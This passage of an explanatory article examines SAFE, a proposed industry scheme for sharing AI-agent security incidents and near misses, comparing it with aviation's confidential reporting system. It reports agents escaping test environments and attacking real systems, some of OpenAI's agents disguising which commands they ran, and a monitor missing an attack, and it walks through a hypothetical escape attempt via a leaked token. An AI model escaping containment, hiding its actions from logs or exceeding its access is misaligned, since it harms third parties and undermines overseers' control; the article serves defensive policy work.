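| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
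| 90 days | Reports on its progress in fixing the problem |

SAFE's reporting deadline of four business days is too long to warn other laboratories in time. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24, so its report would have been due on July 30, five days after AISI's agents began their attacks. The draft's fastest notices go to affected organizations and customers, not to others running similar tests.

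### From a report to advice that others can check

SAFE would analyze the reports to find recurring failures, without assigning blame. Each review would cover the whole system around the agent: the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), one question reviewers would ask is whether a partner had undermined a control that everyone assumed was working. That question applies to Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access.

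Members would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, logs, software versions, credentials and records of who approved what. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, a commentary from a technology company, argues that such a list also determines which incidents exist, because an event without those records becomes invisible. That may be too strong, but whoever ran the agent can supply the records more easily than anyone else. Hugging Face had none of OpenAI's prompts or approvals in July and would have had to leave much of a report blank.

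The advice would come in forms that other companies can test, such as rules for detection software and ready-made configurations. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking outgoing connections by default, listing the permitted targets, having an independent party check the isolation, and monitoring the agent live. It also suggests stopping the run automatically when it is unclear whether the agent is allowed to take an action.

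The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

### Three missing laboratories

The alliance had nearly 40 members when Nvidia announced it on July 27. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them. Amazon and Visa had joined by August 4. On September 2 Nvidia transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined. Google does not appear to have joined either.

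All three laboratories do support Akrites, another of the foundation's projects, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. It coordinates the repair of flaws in important open-source software, so the laboratories evidently don't object to the foundation or to working with competitors. Nobody has said publicly why they stayed out of the alliance. One possible reason is that it campaigns for open models, while their best models are closed.

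Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But many of the alliance's members sell security products or cloud services, and a company that doesn't test dangerous models has little to report. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to report in 2026, have made no such commitment.

In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's main web page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have announced final rules, a list of participants or a first report since then.

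### What a failed attempt can teach

In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues for reporting near misses. When an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no software flaw to patch or catalog. Nobody outside the company hears about an agent that tests a boundary and fails to cross it, but other companies running similar agents need that information because their boundaries may be weaker.

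Failed attempts also happen earlier and more often than successful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 attempts to leave a test environment succeeds. On average, 49 attempts would fail before the first success. A laboratory that reported only successful escapes would leave out about 49 earlier warnings for each escape it reported.

A near miss is also easier to talk about, because at least one barrier held, no customer lost data and nobody is demanding compensation. The developer still has to admit that its agent tried to get out, but that is less damaging than admitting that the agent broke into another organization's database.

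Such reports could overwhelm SAFE, though. Agents run into blocked connections all the time, often while trying to download ordinary software, and an agent that gives up when blocked is doing what its developer wants. An incident is worth reporting if the agent looked for another route, or if it stopped only because of luck, such as an expired password. The draft covers "certain" near misses, so the number of reports will depend largely on how the final rules define them.

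In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a similar system covering AI more broadly, modeled on those in health care and transportation. They reason that tests before release will miss many risks because these depend on context and may appear only after a model is in use. Tests can also cause harm themselves, as they did in several of the 2026 incidents.

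### How pilots report their mistakes

SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once filed an ASRS report after entering a corner of controlled airspace in California without clearance. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought the controller had cleared him to enter. He explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he reported the mistake because he trusted the people who would read the report.

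| Step | Aviation (ASRS) | AI agents (SAFE draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots | Member organizations |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The alliance itself |
| What happens to names | NASA removes them before anyone else sees the report, and sends back proof of filing | Reports are confidential, but the member may also have to publish its own account |
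| Immunity | Limited, for inadvertent violations reported promptly | None |
| What is excluded | Accidents and criminal offenses | Neither; unauthorized access is the first item on the list |
| What others can read | An open database and regular safety bulletins | Recommendations, tests and configurations, where appropriate |

The largest difference is in the row on exclusions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, excludes accidents and crimes from the confidential program, and other investigators handle them. ASRS therefore deals mostly with events that hurt nobody. SAFE would handle break-ins and near misses through the same channel, although a break-in has a victim who may sue and could be a crime.

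NASA's role would be hard to copy. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes the alliance as the body that would analyze the reports, so a laboratory would be reporting its agents' failures to an organization with many competitors and potential customers among its members. Accascina wants public institutions involved from the start. He asks only for a say in how SAFE defines incidents and distributes its lessons, not for a veto or access to confidential reports. An independent institute that held the reports and had no products to sell would be closer to NASA than the alliance is.

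Removing names from reports protects pilots because there are so many of them. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* says that ASRS has received more than a million reports and that no reporter's identity has ever leaked. There are so few leading AI developers that readers could recognize one from a report that doesn't name it. SAFE could wait until three members had reported the same behavior and then publish a single account. Meanwhile, the other members would need a private warning, since the third report might take months to arrive.

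Developers would most like to keep the immunity. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would offer it to AI companies after a summer of escapes. He is probably right about break-ins, but immunity for near misses would not deprive any victim of a claim. Regulators could promise not to penalize a developer for an inadvertent near miss that it reports promptly, which is roughly the bargain the FAA made with pilots.

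Letting individuals report would also work well at AI laboratories. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the ExploitGym test in June, a colleague who disagreed had no outside body to tell. A laboratory could agree in advance that staff may report near misses to SAFE without breaking their confidentiality agreements. Some reports would be mistaken, but the analysts could call the people who sent them to ask questions.

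Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without waiting for the pilot to report it. Cloud companies are the nearest equivalent for AI. By his account, a cloud firewall detected an escape by ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team training ROME first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and identified the agent as the cause only after matching the firewall's timestamps to the training records. SAFE invites cloud providers to join, so a report could come from a company that had no part in building the agent.

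Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is useful but overstates how reliable the harness is as a record. A pilot can't rewrite a flight recorder, whereas METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had disguised which commands they ran. The evidence rules should therefore require at least one log that the agent can't alter.

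### A hypothetical near miss, from report to guidance

In this invented case, a laboratory asks an agent to break into a fictional online shop inside a closed test network. The shop's server crashes. The agent finds a real shop with the same name and tries to connect to it, but the firewall blocks the connection. It then notices that the firewall allows access to one outside site, a code-hosting site, and tries to relay its traffic through it using an access token that a stranger left in a public file. The attempt fails because the token has expired. A monitor alerts the staff, who stop the run.

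The real shop has seen nothing, and the code-hosting site has logged one failed login among millions. Only an old token prevented an intrusion.

The laboratory saves its logs and tells the token's owner that the token is public. On Friday, four business days later, it sends SAFE a confidential report containing the instructions, the commands, the firewall settings and the model's version, but not the token.

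A SAFE analyst calls to ask why the firewall allowed the code-hosting site and learns that the evaluator running the network added it after the laboratory had checked the isolation. The evaluator wanted agents to be able to install software. The analyst then asks other members, without naming the laboratory, to search for runs in which an agent contacted an outside address after its target went down. Two of them find such runs.

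SAFE now has a pattern from three companies, and the cause is partly technical and partly a failure to tell a partner about a change. It publishes a page of advice and a short policy that software can read:

```yaml
outgoing_connections: deny
allowed_targets:
  - 10.0.5.20
recheck_isolation: after_every_network_change
stop_run_if:
  target_unreachable_seconds: 60
  attempts_outside_allowed_targets: 2
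```

The second stopping rule ignores a single stray connection but ends the run when the agent tries again.

Any company can check the advice by switching off the target in its own test network and seeing whether the run stops within a minute. Even if it stops in all of 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That's a reason to also keep the firewall rule, which works even when nobody stops the run.

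### Whether reports would teach attackers

A good account of how an agent escaped can also be used to repeat the escape. The risk is greatest when the agent used an unpatched flaw, which belongs in coordinated vulnerability disclosure rather than in the shared report. Akrites already handles such flaws in open-source software, through a process that the Linux Foundation (2026) describes as built on "confidentiality-first principles".

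Describing agents' behavior is less dangerous. Criminals gain little from reading that agents look for another target when the first one crashes, but an evaluator can use that information the same day. Details of what a monitor missed are more sensitive. Anthropic's account of how its monitor missed most of the PyPI attack could help someone evade a similar monitor, but it could also help other laboratories fix theirs. SAFE could give members the full explanation first and publish only the remedy until members have had time to apply it.

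The collection of reports may be a bigger risk than any single publication. It would hold transcripts, stolen credentials and the unfixed weaknesses of many companies in one place, making it an attractive target for spies. SAFE could reduce this risk by leaving the raw logs with the member and asking for extracts when an analyst needs them. This would slow the analysis and let the member choose the extracts, but a thief would find much less.

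### Confidential reports and public accountability

Accascina asks whether secrecy would protect the company whose system failed or the people still exposed to the same failure. He worries that damage to a company's reputation will come to count as a danger to the public. His proposed default is "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. A company could correct errors in SAFE's account of its incident but could not decide alone whether to publish it.

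The draft is less strict than that. Its 30-day public report is subject to legal constraints, and a company's lawyers can nearly always find a constraint to cite. The Linux Foundation also says that SAFE isn't focused on enforcement, so a member that missed a deadline might face only criticism from other members.

The draft offers some protection against a cover-up. Members must notify affected organizations before anyone else, and TinyFish quotes a clause under which regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". A confidential report would not replace one that the law requires. Many near misses never become public now, so confidentiality would hide little that people can currently see.

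The clause that protects affected organizations also discourages reporting. A plaintiff's lawyer could demand the thorough records that SAFE asks members to keep, and a voluntary agreement can't prevent that. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the industry needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope. Such rules would help developers predict their liability from a report, even if they didn't reduce it.

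### The sponsors' interest in open models

NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* has a few paragraphs on SAFE and many more on alliance members' security products. Red Hat, another drafter, argued for open-weight models by citing the Hugging Face incident, in which a closed model caused the damage and an open one helped with the cleanup. The alliance launched while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and it argued that defenders should not be denied access to capable open systems. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that many such initiatives try to set standards before governments legislate.

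Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the alliance, and welcomed its move to a neutral host. The move addresses Nvidia's formal control but does less to limit influence, since the companies that supply engineers and drafts will still shape the rules.

SAFE's processes are supposed to apply equally to open and closed models, but the reporting burden would probably be uneven. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with private copies, so it would have nothing to report about them. After a few years, SAFE's records could make open models look safer than they are, which would suit several of the drafters. Any statistics SAFE publishes should therefore show who ran each agent and who could observe it.

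SAFE's advice is harder to bias, as long as it describes a control and lets companies choose how to build it. A laboratory can then block outgoing connections without buying anything from Nvidia, and can run the published test to check whether the block works.
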